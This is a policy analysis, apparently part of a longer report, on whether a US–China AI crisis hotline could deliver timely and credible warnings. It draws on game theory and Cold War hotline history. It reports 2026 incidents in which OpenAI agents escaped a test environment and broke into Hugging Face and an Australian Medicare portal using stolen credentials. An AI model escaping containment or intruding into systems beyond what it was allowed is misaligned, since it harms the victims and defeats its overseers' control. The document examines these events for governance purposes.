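| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

The Australian government received the email 84 days after the breach, counting from the American date. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and 29 more to report it, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from a public inbox. A well-staffed contact point could have shortened only those nine days, about a tenth of the total delay.

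The 54 days would probably have been longer if the Hugging Face attack had not become public. After it did, OpenAI began searching through what it described as billions of agent runs and found the Medicare breach. Nobody at Services Australia had noticed anything, since the agent had read some files and left the portal working. There may be other intrusions of this kind that neither the developer nor the target has found.

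The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI told ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts". It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. The same lesson applies to governments, because a warning delayed until every fact is certain will usually come too late.

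OpenAI, an American company, wrote directly to a friendly government, Australia's. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the notice had gone through the AI incident channel, the company would first have had to tell an American official, adding at least one step.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack first. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the same institute that published Karson and Koh's proposal, dates the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment to around 9 July and the attack to 11 to 13 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled the later dates from OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August.

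| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | An AI agent is attacking; staff contain and stop it | Has not found the escape |
| 16 July | Announces the attack without knowing who is behind it | Asks Hugging Face whether it has been affected |
| 18–19 July | Still does not know the source | Finds evidence of the escape and begins to investigate |
| 20 July | Learns that the agents were OpenAI's | Realises that the two incidents are the same |
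| 21 July | | Announces publicly that its models did it |

AI-assisted monitoring raised the first alarm, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack happened on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face then went to the police, still without a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

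So OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack seven days after the attack had ended. A warning from Washington to the victim's government on 20 July would have been accurate but too late to stop the attack. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee complained that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

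Outsiders took even longer to learn what had happened. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. A foreign government relying on public statements would have struggled to match the incident to its own records.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic reported late. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had committed breaches dating back to April, at least three months earlier. That interval does not show when Anthropic found out, since a company may investigate and tell the victims before it tells the public.

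### Detection, attribution and the decision to call

The timelines contain three separate delays, and a faster communication link does little about any of them.

How quickly an incident is detected depends largely on who gets hurt. If an agent reads files without permission, the victim may not notice, but if it disrupts a large platform, the platform will notice even if the agent's developer doesn't. In the incidents that most need a hotline, such as one that shuts down a hospital, the victim would probably know within hours. That only partly helps the hotline, because the government that is supposed to send the warning would still not know.

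Attribution means working out whose system is responsible. Three days after Hugging Face stopped the attack, it could say that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but not which model the agent used. According to SecurityBrief UK, it did not know whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used one that anybody can download and run. If the model was freely available, identifying it would not have shown who was responsible, because its developer doesn't control who uses it. Covino and colleagues expect attribution to get harder as such models become more capable. They recommend a common format for security alerts about agents, and permanent identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Identifiers would help trace agents whose developers follow the rules, but criminals would leave them off.

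Slow attribution also makes it unclear which line to use. In VOA's report, Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and Karson and Koh would keep deliberate attacks off their channel. But a government that has just discovered an intruder in its networks can't tell whether it is facing an accident or an attack. If it waits to find out before using the channel, it will miss the period when the other side's help is most valuable.

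The remaining delay comes from deciding whether the event is serious enough to call about. Australian cybersecurity staff rated the Medicare breach as low impact, and a briefing for the minister repeated that rating. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Yet the minister had asked for an urgent meeting, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". Both judgements were reasonable, since the staff were assessing damage to an old statistics portal, while the minister and Albanese were reacting to a foreign company's software breaking into a government system. A duty officer on an AI hotline would have to decide which judgement to act on, and the US–China channel still has no public trigger to guide that decision.

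### What developers have to report

Paul Triolo, the consultant whose broad threshold for calls came up earlier, told VOA that the two governments must first require major AI companies at home to report serious incidents, and only then can they agree on when to notify each other. He suggests dedicated technical staff for the work, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Lee and Hedlin agree, writing in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate article, that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would need.

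In the United States, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about security incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Some states have their own laws, but Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. If so, the best-known AI incident of the year could have gone unreported without anyone breaking those laws. Even if an incident were reportable, the report would be little more than a summary.

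According to Lee and Hedlin, the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not oblige them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for reports. Separately, the administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacking, but it is not a regulator, and somebody else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

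The government also has few people to check a report once it arrives. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which Karson and Koh wanted as the technical partner for the channel, has an annual budget of 15 million dollars. Lee and Hedlin compare this with almost 90 million dollars for its British counterpart, although British developers released one notable model last year and American developers released 59. Checking was a considerable part of the delay in Australia, where Services Australia needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm what OpenAI had told it in a single email.

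Chinese law gives the authorities more power over companies. Developers must register their models and obtain approval before releasing them, and a draft cybercrime law would require them to monitor for people using their models to write malicious code, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The Cyberspace Administration has also called for traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. But no law requires developers to test their models for dangers such as helping with chemical or biological weapons. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026.

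China's difficulty seems to be getting the information to someone who understands it. Responsibility is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the science ministry and other agencies. In the version of their article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes. These institutes have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. An official with the power to order a company to open its records may therefore not know what to look for.

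Fear of punishment could also slow reports in China. NDTV, drawing on The New York Times, describes a common view there that the state could deal with a rogue AI by switching it off, blocking the internet and detaining the people responsible. That may well stop an incident quickly once the state knows about it, but an engineer who expects to be detained has a strong reason to spend another day making sure the problem is real before reporting it. American companies have a similar but weaker incentive, since Australia's task force is considering whether OpenAI broke the law.

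Rules that apply when a company releases a model would also miss much of what happened in 2026. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). Covino and colleagues therefore want the American government's voluntary framework for advanced models to cover a model as soon as a company starts using it internally. Governments need reports from that stage to use a hotline in time, because the agents escaped during training and testing.

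### How fast is too fast?

A warning arrives in time only if

detection + attribution + report to the government + decision to send < time left to act

In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped around 9 July, and OpenAI understood what they had done on 20 July. Detection and attribution together took about 11 days, but the attack was over after four. Even if OpenAI had told Washington within the hour and Washington had sent a hotline message a minute later, the message would have arrived about a week after the attack ended.

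The agents' speed did not make much difference either. They took more than 17,600 actions, according to the analysis summarised in Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. But one agent had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before that burst of activity, which is enough time for many phone calls. If OpenAI had noticed the escape on the first day, a warning could have reached Hugging Face before most of the damage.

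The speed argument is much stronger where one automated system responds to another. Suppose that an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese military network and automated defences there struck back within seconds, setting off an automated American response. No human would take part in the first exchange, so a hotline could not prevent it, though officials could use one afterwards to stop a second. Requiring a person to approve any retaliation would be better protection, because it would give officials a few minutes to call. Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions. If their armed forces follow that principle, the hotline becomes more useful.

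A hotline call that comes too late to limit the damage from an intrusion could still help prevent a worse conflict. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, EconoTimes reports. A government that suspects an attack may spend days deciding how to respond. The Hugging Face attack stopped on 13 July, but its origin remained unknown for another week. Had the target been a Chinese state company, Beijing might have spent that week deciding whether to retaliate, and an explanation on 20 July could still have influenced its decision.

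### Asking instead of warning

Proponents of a hotline can also point out that the victim's government could send the first message, asking "is this yours?" before anybody at the other end knew the answer. In the Hugging Face case, a foreign victim could have asked this by 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its own agents.

The question might not have produced a quick answer. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 16 July, when OpenAI asked about the effects of the attack, apparently thinking it might be a victim. OpenAI took four more days to see that its own agents were the attackers. The two investigations were connected only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the attackers had used them. An inquiry is therefore far more useful if it includes technical evidence that the other side can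 search for in its own records. Karson and Koh's plan to limit the channel to technical facts would suit this well.

The receiving government must also be able to find the answer. An American official who received such a question in July could have telephoned the main AI companies, but no specific federal duty required them to report, and OpenAI would probably have told him in good faith that it knew of nothing. A Chinese official could demand answers but might need days to find an agency able to check them. The victim's government would still learn from a truthful "we don't know" that the search had begun. But if the answer later changed to "it was ours", that government might wonder whether the first answer had been honest.

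The worked example assumed that in half of all crises, a government learns of the incident in time. For incidents inside companies, the events of 2026 suggest a much lower figure. If the figure is one in ten and the other assumptions for a text line stay the same, warnings help in fewer than 3 crises in 100.

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.027

Suppose that in 40 of the other 90 crises, the victim's government notices the trouble and asks the other government about it. If nine in ten of those questions get through, the other government has 36 to investigate. It might trace the source in time for a quarter of them, or 9, and the victim might believe half of those answers.

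40 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 4.5

Together the two uses would help in about 7 crises in 100, mostly through questions. These figures are invented, and two or three incidents are too few to estimate real ones. But the calculation suggests that designers of an AI hotline should plan for questions at least as carefully as for warnings. Public descriptions of the US–China channel mention only notification.

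The other reply is that Triolo's order could be reversed, with the channel coming first and prompting the domestic rules. A government that had promised to report serious incidents would look foolish if it learned about them from the newspapers, so it would have a reason to make companies disclose them. Lee and Hedlin urge both governments to use the planned dialogue to pursue domestic reform, with binding rules on testing and outside audits in the United States and a clearer division of work among the agencies in China. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, quoted in VOA's report, likewise thinks the first talks should cover what each country can do within its own system.

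So far there is little evidence that a hotline creates pressure for reporting rules. In 2026 that pressure came from incidents. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a task force and had a further argument for AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. A hotline played no part in these responses. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force has started work on reporting mechanisms. The promise to China may have encouraged this work, but the Hugging Face attack would be reason enough for it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also lists the absence of private companies among the reasons to doubt the arrangement. If the channel opens while reporting is still voluntary, the American officials who run it will depend on companies choosing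 to tell them about incidents, as Services Australia did.

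## Would the message be believed? Cheap talk and false reassurance

Suppose American officials learn of an accident in time and write to Beijing. They say that an AI agent now moving through Chinese networks escaped from a laboratory and that nobody sent it. A duty officer reads the message, but the officer's superiors still have to decide whether to believe it. If Washington had launched the agent on purpose, it would have good reason to send the same message.

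Some critics conclude that an AI crisis hotline would be useless because rivals would not believe any message they received on it. Others fear that a rival would believe a lie, which would give an attacker more time.

### When free words inform

Cheap talk can be informative even though the receiver cannot check it. When a friend texts that she is waiting outside the station, people believe her because she wants them to find her.

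Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models communication between two sides that want slightly different things. A Sender knows something that a Receiver does not, and the Receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the Sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. The further apart their interests are, the fewer ranges there can be.

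Suppose one government has to tell another how serious an accident is, on a scale from 0 to 100 where every value is equally likely beforehand. The receiver wants an accurate estimate, but the sender wants that estimate to be 10 points below the truth, to limit its embarrassment. The receiver couldn't take an exact score at face value, because it would know the sender had shaded it downwards. But it could believe two labels, "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. On reading "minor" it would guess 35, the middle of that band, and on reading "serious" it would guess 85. If the accident rates exactly 70, the sender wants a guess of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between the labels. Below 70 it does better with "minor" and above 70 with "serious", so it never gains by using the wrong label.

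If the sender wants to lower the score by only 2 points, the same arithmetic allows up to five labels. If he wants to lower it by 25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from any label. An incident form with a few coarse categories is therefore likely to get more honest answers than one that requires a precise score, as long as both governments broadly want to bring the accident under control.

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, but the receiver learns nothing useful if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system in a third country is close to the case of shared interests, since Washington and Beijing would both want to stop it. Even hostile governments can briefly share an interest. The Christian Science Monitor reports that in February 2023 the White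 House told the Kremlin of President Biden's unannounced trip to Kyiv hours before he left Washington. Neither government wanted a Russian missile to kill him, so Moscow had little reason to doubt the notice.

An accident claim after an intrusion is much harder to believe, because the attacker and the victim want opposite things from it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why rivals misreport. War is costly, so there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states can still miss it, because each has private information about its own strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so its rival discounts what it hears. A state that has secretly attacked is instead tempted to understate what it did, since the victim's doubt gives it more time.

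Fearon's other explanation is that states may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI and argues that the lack of credible promises is the greater danger in the period before one state develops a system far beyond human ability. A hotline is little help with that, because a rival that believes a message about today's accident still doesn't know what the sender will do with a much stronger system next year.

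### Seventy accidents and thirty attacks

Suppose a state discovers an AI-driven intrusion and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is an accident and a 30 per cent chance that it is an attack. The state thinks leaving an attack unanswered is four times as bad as retaliating for an accident, so it will retaliate if it puts the chance of an attack above 20 per cent. If it receives no message, it will retaliate.

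Now the other side writes to say that the intrusion was an accident. Every government that really had an accident would send this message, and suppose that half of attackers would too. Out of 100 such intrusions, the message would follow 70 accidents and 15 attacks. The chance that a given sender is an attacker is

15 / (70 + 15) = 17.6 per cent

and the state holds back. But then every attacker can see that the claim works and costs nothing. Once all 30 attackers make it, the chance returns to 30 per cent and the words are worthless. Words alone restrain the victim only while fewer than about 58 per cent of attackers are willing to use them.

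Some attackers might not want to deny responsibility, because a state that attacks to extract concessions has to let the victim know who did it. But spies and saboteurs prefer deniability, and most secret intrusions into computer networks are espionage or sabotage.

A costly signal, meaning an act that a dishonest sender would be unwilling to copy, is much stronger evidence of an accident. The sender could shut the system down, or give the victim what it needs to block it. If only one attacker in ten would do the same, the signal would come from 70 accidents and 3 attacks.

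3 / (70 + 3) = 4.1 per cent

The table shows the mistakes in 100 intrusions, counting each retaliation against an accident as 1 and each unanswered attack as 4 to match the 20 per cent threshold.

| What the victim receives | Retaliations against accidents | Attacks left unanswered | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Words that half of attackers would use; victim believes them | 0 | 15 | 60 |
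| Words that all attackers use; victim ignores them | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Words that all attackers use; victim believes them | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| An act that one attacker in ten copies | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| The same act, but half of those who had an accident cannot perform it | 35 | 3 | 47 |

If the victim government ignores worthless messages, it is exactly as well off as it would be with no hotline, so the line is merely symbolic. The line does harm only if the government keeps believing a claim that every attacker makes, in which case total harm rises from 70 to 120.

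The last row shows that costly signals make anyone who can't send one look guilty. Of the 62 senders who do nothing, 27 (44 per cent) are attackers, so the victim retaliates against all 62, including the 35 who had accidents. An innocent government might be unable to switch off software it does not control, or unwilling to give away secrets to prove its case.

### Afghanistan, 1979

A false reassurance does harm only if the recipient believes it, and Jimmy Carter did not believe Moscow's in December 1979. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and Moscow told the American ambassador on 27 December that the Afghan leadership had invited them. UPI (1979) reported that Carter used the direct line the next day to demand their withdrawal. His message, which Alpha History reproduces, said that his government could "in no way accept" the Soviet explanation.

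Leonid Brezhnev's reply repeated the claim that the Afghan government had asked for troops. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, approved the text on 29 December, according to the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). Brezhnev maintained that the Afghan government had been making the request for almost two years, most recently on 26 December. He promised to withdraw the troops completely as soon as the reasons for the request no longer existed, but they stayed until 1989.

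Carter later said in an interview for the National Security Archive that he knew Brezhnev's response "was not honest", since the Soviet forces had brought their own leader with them to install in Kabul. *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon's study of the two men's hotline messages, reports that Carter scribbled on his copy of the letter that the leaders who had "requested" the Soviet presence "were assassinated". Afghan leaders really had asked for troops, so Brezhnev's story was misleading rather than invented. That made the lie more plausible, but Carter still didn't believe it. American officials had their own information about the invasion, including a count of at least 350 Soviet flights since Christmas.

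The hotline added nothing to this deception, which Moscow had already tried through the ambassador. The lie also came after the troops had moved, when it could at most soften the reaction. Critics worry about a lie that arrives early, while the victim has no evidence of its own, and we can learn little about that from the Afghan case.

It does show how far trust on the line had already fallen. In February 1979 China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, about two weeks after the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had visited Washington. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that the two events were unconnected, but Simon and Simon found that his message never said so. Brezhnev asked in reply whether the timing was "a simple coincidence". The United States was innocent but failed to clear itself, in part because Carter left out the denial. That September, Carter insisted over the hotline that a Soviet brigade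 in Cuba was a genuine concern. According to Simon and Simon, he did not believe this in private. The brigade had been there since 1962, and Brezhnev called the story contrived.

### The election warning of 2016

The Washington–Moscow link closest in purpose to an AI incident channel is for cyber incidents. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock, to make "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern" (official text, The American Presidency Project).

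On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia about cyber activity aimed at state election systems. It reminded Moscow that international law, including the law for armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and added "We will hold Russia to those standards", according to NBC Philadelphia. This threat had the same weakness as an accident claim, because a bluffing government could have sent it too.

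Accounts differ on how clear the message was. Emptywheel's blog post *One day after senior intelligence official leaks details of red phone call* (2016) recounts that a senior intelligence official told NBC the message was "muddled" and drew no bright line. But the columnist David Ignatius, in the Wiener Zeitung's *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*, quotes a description of it as "a very clear statement". If American insiders disagreed about how clear their own message was, Russian readers may also have been unsure what it meant.

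An administration official told The Washington Post that Russia's answer was "noncommittal". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said afterwards that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", according to CyberScoop. Ignatius reports that officials were not ready to say that deterrence had worked, and it is just as possible that Russia had already finished what it meant to do. Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the link as an ordinary telephone line for heads of state, a description that VOA rated false.

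The noncommittal answer matters most for an AI channel. A guilty government asked "is this yours?" can promise to look into the matter instead of confessing or inventing a story. An innocent government still searching its records would write much the same, so the victim learns little from either reply in the first days.

Emptywheel was alarmed that an official had leaked criticism of the exchange. The post's title notes that Russia cut back communications with Washington a day later, which may have been a coincidence. Carter had been indiscreet too, discussing Brezhnev's reply on television and calling it false. A government that expects its messages to end up in the newspapers will be slower to admit an accident, though an admission that could humiliate the sender is easier to believe.

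### Stalling and impersonation

The Washington Times (2020) reported growing fears among American specialists and officials that new crisis lines with China could serve as tools of attack or deception. James Fanell, a retired Navy captain and former director of intelligence for the US Pacific Fleet, described a narrower fear in the article. He thought China might make American commanders "dependent upon such a protocol" and then fail to answer in the middle of a crisis.

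Unnamed analysts in the article warned that Beijing could exploit a hotline during an offensive in the South China Sea, while American officers wasted the first minutes trying to reach people who had no intention of responding. The article also claims "mounting evidence" that Chinese or Russian officers could fake their way through a call and preserve the element of surprise, but gives no example. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told the paper that in an era of hacking, spoofing and deep fakes, hearing "happy talk" from the other end would not necessarily resolve a crisis. He thought that hotlines work only where the two parties have at least a grudging respect for each other, and can otherwise make a crisis worse.

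Fanell's objection is weaker now than it was in 2020. Since China refused a call about the balloon in 2023, American commanders are unlikely to rely on a Chinese promise to answer the phone for their defence. A commander could still lose time waiting for an answer, but standing orders can prevent that by telling him to act on what he sees while someone else phones.

A sender could stall a victim better with messages than with silence, for example by writing every few hours that its engineers had nearly found the fault while the agent went on copying files. The harm depends on what the victim puts off while it waits. It can disconnect a server or cancel stolen passwords without deciding whether the sender is honest, because neither step harms the other side. Only retaliation has to wait for that judgement, and a state can usually retaliate for a computer intrusion a week later almost as well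 as on the same day. Delay is much more dangerous in the South China Sea, where an officer who holds his fire for five minutes because of a false message about a malfunction may lose his ship.

Impersonation worried the first users of the Washington–Moscow line too. When the two leaders began exchanging messages in June 1967, the Soviet side asked more than once whether President Lyndon Johnson was physically at the American end, according to the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, an ambassador who was in the room, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Even genuine messages caused confusion. The American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, so Johnson's first message began "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. A written link with encryption and a fixed format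 is a sensible defence against voice deepfakes, but it doesn't stop a genuine official from lying.

By contrast, Patricia Kim, then at the US Institute of Peace, told The Washington Times that governments need working hotlines most when relations are bad and misperception is likely. She is right about the need, but she does not answer O'Hanlon's point that bad relations also make the messages harder to believe.

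### The USS Liberty, 1967

Proponents should cite the hotline exchange of 8 June 1967, during the Six Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American ship USS Liberty in the eastern Mediterranean, and American carriers launched aircraft towards the war zone, where the Soviet Union was backing the Arab side. The declassified papers in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* indicate that Moscow was watching American and British forces closely, and that Johnson's staff thought Kosygin had considered sending more aircraft to Egypt two days earlier.

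| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:11 | The Pentagon learns by telephone that the Liberty is under attack |
| 9:39 | The Sixth Fleet's commander authorises his pilots to use force, including destruction, against attackers he cannot yet identify |
| 10:15 | A State Department official tells the Soviet embassy that eight aircraft are going to investigate |
| 10:40 | The commander orders "Recall all strikes" |
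| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives Israel's message that it attacked by mistake |
| 11:17 | Johnson writes to Kosygin on the hotline |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies that he has passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt |

Johnson told Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that investigation was "the sole purpose" of the flight, and asked him to inform the proper parties. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said governments had created the link partly to avoid misreading each other's military moves. Thompson called the exchange "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

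But the innocent explanation was not quite true. *Memorandum for the Record* (Gettys, 1967), a Pentagon summary from that afternoon, records that the carriers launched armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the Liberty. In *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet*, Martin (1967) had given them permission to fight, and he had already called them back by the time Johnson wrote. So the president told Kosygin that planes were on their way to investigate, when they had been sent to fight and then ordered to return. This was probably due to haste or simplification rather than deceit, and Johnson was right about what mattered to Moscow, that nobody was about to attack Egypt. Yet if Soviet listeners had picked up the 9:39 order, Kosygin would have had good reason to think Johnson was lying.

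A first account of an AI accident is likely to contain such errors, since OpenAI needed days to understand what its agents had done. A sender can reduce the damage by saying which parts it knows and which it is guessing.

Kosygin probably accepted the explanation because it was easy to check. Soviet forces were tracking the fleet, and eight aircraft that turn back cannot be the start of an offensive. Both governments also wanted to stay out of the war, so the exchange was close to the case in which cheap talk works because the two sides share interests.

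### Israel's apology

Israel sent Washington its own claim of an accident that morning, and it had a more mixed reception. It reached American commanders a little over two hours after the attack, with "abject apologies" and news that Israeli helicopters were helping with the rescue. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of the notice "in itself may have avoided very serious consequences".

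Many of the Americans did not believe the attack was a mistake. At a meeting the next day Clark Clifford, an adviser to the president, said it was "inconceivable that it was accident", and a margin note in the minutes records that Johnson "subscribed 100%". On 10 June an American official told the ambassador that Washington could find "no satisfactory explanation", according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

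In its message, Israel admitted attacking the ship and said it had not meant to. The Americans believed the admission at once, since a country trying to escape blame would hardly own up to attacking an American warship. They doubted the excuse, which was cheap talk. The admission was still useful, because American pilots had been flying towards an unknown enemy near the Egyptian coast and might have blamed the wrong country.

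The same holds for an AI intrusion. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company, Beijing would have learned a great deal from the admission "they are ours," even if it had dismissed "they escaped" as an excuse. But an attacker who expects exposure might confess early and plead an accident, so an admission does not prove innocence. Israel was also a friend, and Washington was never likely to go to war with it, whereas an admission from a rival might provoke the retaliation the sender hoped to avoid.

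### Reputation, costly acts and other sources

Proponents have three replies to the charge that words on a hotline are worthless. The political scientist Anne Sartori, in her 2005 book *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, argues that states mostly tell each other the truth because they want rivals to believe them next time. A state caught bluffing loses the use of diplomacy for a while and has to make its point by more burdensome means. She thinks this partly explains the disaster of 1950. China's warning that it would enter the Korean War was sincere, but Washington took it for a bluff because China had recently made threats over Taiwan that it did not carry out.

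Reputation can help the receiver judge whether to believe a message, and governments do keep track of it. *Jimmy's Tale of Russian Deceit* (1980), a press clipping in the CIA's archive, reports that the Afghan exchange was not Carter's first encounter with "Soviet duplicity". He had already told visitors in 1978 about an experience with the Soviet foreign minister.

The argument from reputation is strongest when the two sides deal with each other often and the stakes each time are modest. An AI hotline might carry a serious message only once in several years, between officials who have never corresponded. And a government planning one decisive attack would give up its reputation for honesty to gain a day. Reputation therefore gives the least protection against the most harmful lies. Simon and Simon see the Washington–Moscow line as an "island of trust" in a hostile relationship, where leaders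 felt bound to be more honest than usual. But by their account, this habit of honesty had broken down by the end of 1979, after less than three years of misuse by both sides.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, also from 2005, offers a stronger reply, which is to back words with acts. The act must require a sacrifice that a hostile state would refuse to make, without being so risky that a well-meaning state would also refuse for fear of exploitation. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed by accepting unequal arms cuts and giving up positions that an expansionist leader would have kept. He also withdrew from Afghanistan. Brezhnev had promised to do so in 1979, but the promise required no sacrifice and nobody in Washington believed him.

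Some messages that look like cheap talk are risky to send. According to Ruhl, General Milley allegedly told his Chinese counterpart in their 2020 call, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time". A general planning a surprise attack could say the same thing. But an American officer who promises a rival advance warning runs a serious risk at home if the promise becomes public, and this may have made Milley's promise more credible.

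The remaining reply is that governments check the claims they receive, and a hotline gives them both a claim to investigate and a way to send back what they find. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote that Israel was still advancing into Syria and that the Soviet Union would act, with military means if necessary, unless Israel stopped within hours. To check this, Johnson's advisers brought in Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, who tried to reach friendly governments with diplomats still in Damascus. They suspected that Kosygin was right about the advance, and sent a calm answer. Later that day they learned from televised proceedings at the United Nations that Israel regarded a ceasefire as in effect, and they included this in their next message.

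### Checking a claim about AI

An AI accident is in some ways harder to check than a flight of aircraft. The Hugging Face agents coordinated with each other, used stolen credentials and took thousands of deliberate steps, as hired hackers would have done, so their behaviour did not show whether a person had wanted the attack. A hostile state could give an agent a vague instruction, let it run, and truthfully report that nobody had ordered that particular break-in.

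Each new escape from a laboratory also makes it easier to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. If nine in ten intrusions were accidents, the state in the worked example would put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, below its threshold, and hold back even without a message.

An honest message may also be wrong. In 1967 Washington was explaining what its own aircraft were doing, but an American official reporting an AI accident would be passing on what a company had told him. Beijing would have to trust both the official's honesty and the company's competence, without direct knowledge of either.

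On the other hand, software leaves records that anybody can copy and send in minutes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. An AI accident claim can fall anywhere between these, depending on the evidence that comes with it. "It was an accident" is cheap talk. If the sender also lists the addresses the agent used, the times of its actions and the passwords it stole, the victim can compare the list with its own logs the same day. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations through such a match. If governments agreed in advance on what evidence should come with an accident claim, a refusal to send it would also be informative, though some innocent states would refuse in order to protect secrets.

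Matching records show that the sender is telling the truth about whose agent it was and what it did, but they do not show intent. To judge intent, the victim needs to look for actions an attacker would avoid, such as explaining how the agent gets in and how to lock it out. An attacker who did that would defeat their own attack. The victim should test the instructions before applying them, because a hostile sender could use a fake repair to create another way in.

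Damage to the sender's own side is also evidence of an accident. The OpenAI agents of 2026 broke into an American company and a portal belonging to an American ally, targets that no plausible American attack plan would include. If the agent in Chinese hospitals were disrupting American hospitals too, the claim of an accident would be much easier to believe.

Shutting the system down is weaker evidence of an accident once the damage is done. An attacker who stops an agent while it is sabotaging a power grid gives up what he wanted, but a spy who has already copied the files loses nothing by switching the agent off and apologising. The assumption that only one attacker in ten would shut the system down is reasonable while the damage is still going on, but one in ten is far too low afterwards.

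In Ruhl's South China Sea scenario, the American commander could make a very persuasive offer by telling the PLA that the drones have malfunctioned and that it may shoot them down without any American response. An attacker who said that would be inviting the other side to destroy his weapons. The Chinese officers also wouldn't need to believe the story, since they would be safe whether or not it was true. But a commander would need authority to make the offer within minutes, and his government would have to decide beforehand which systems it was prepared to lose.

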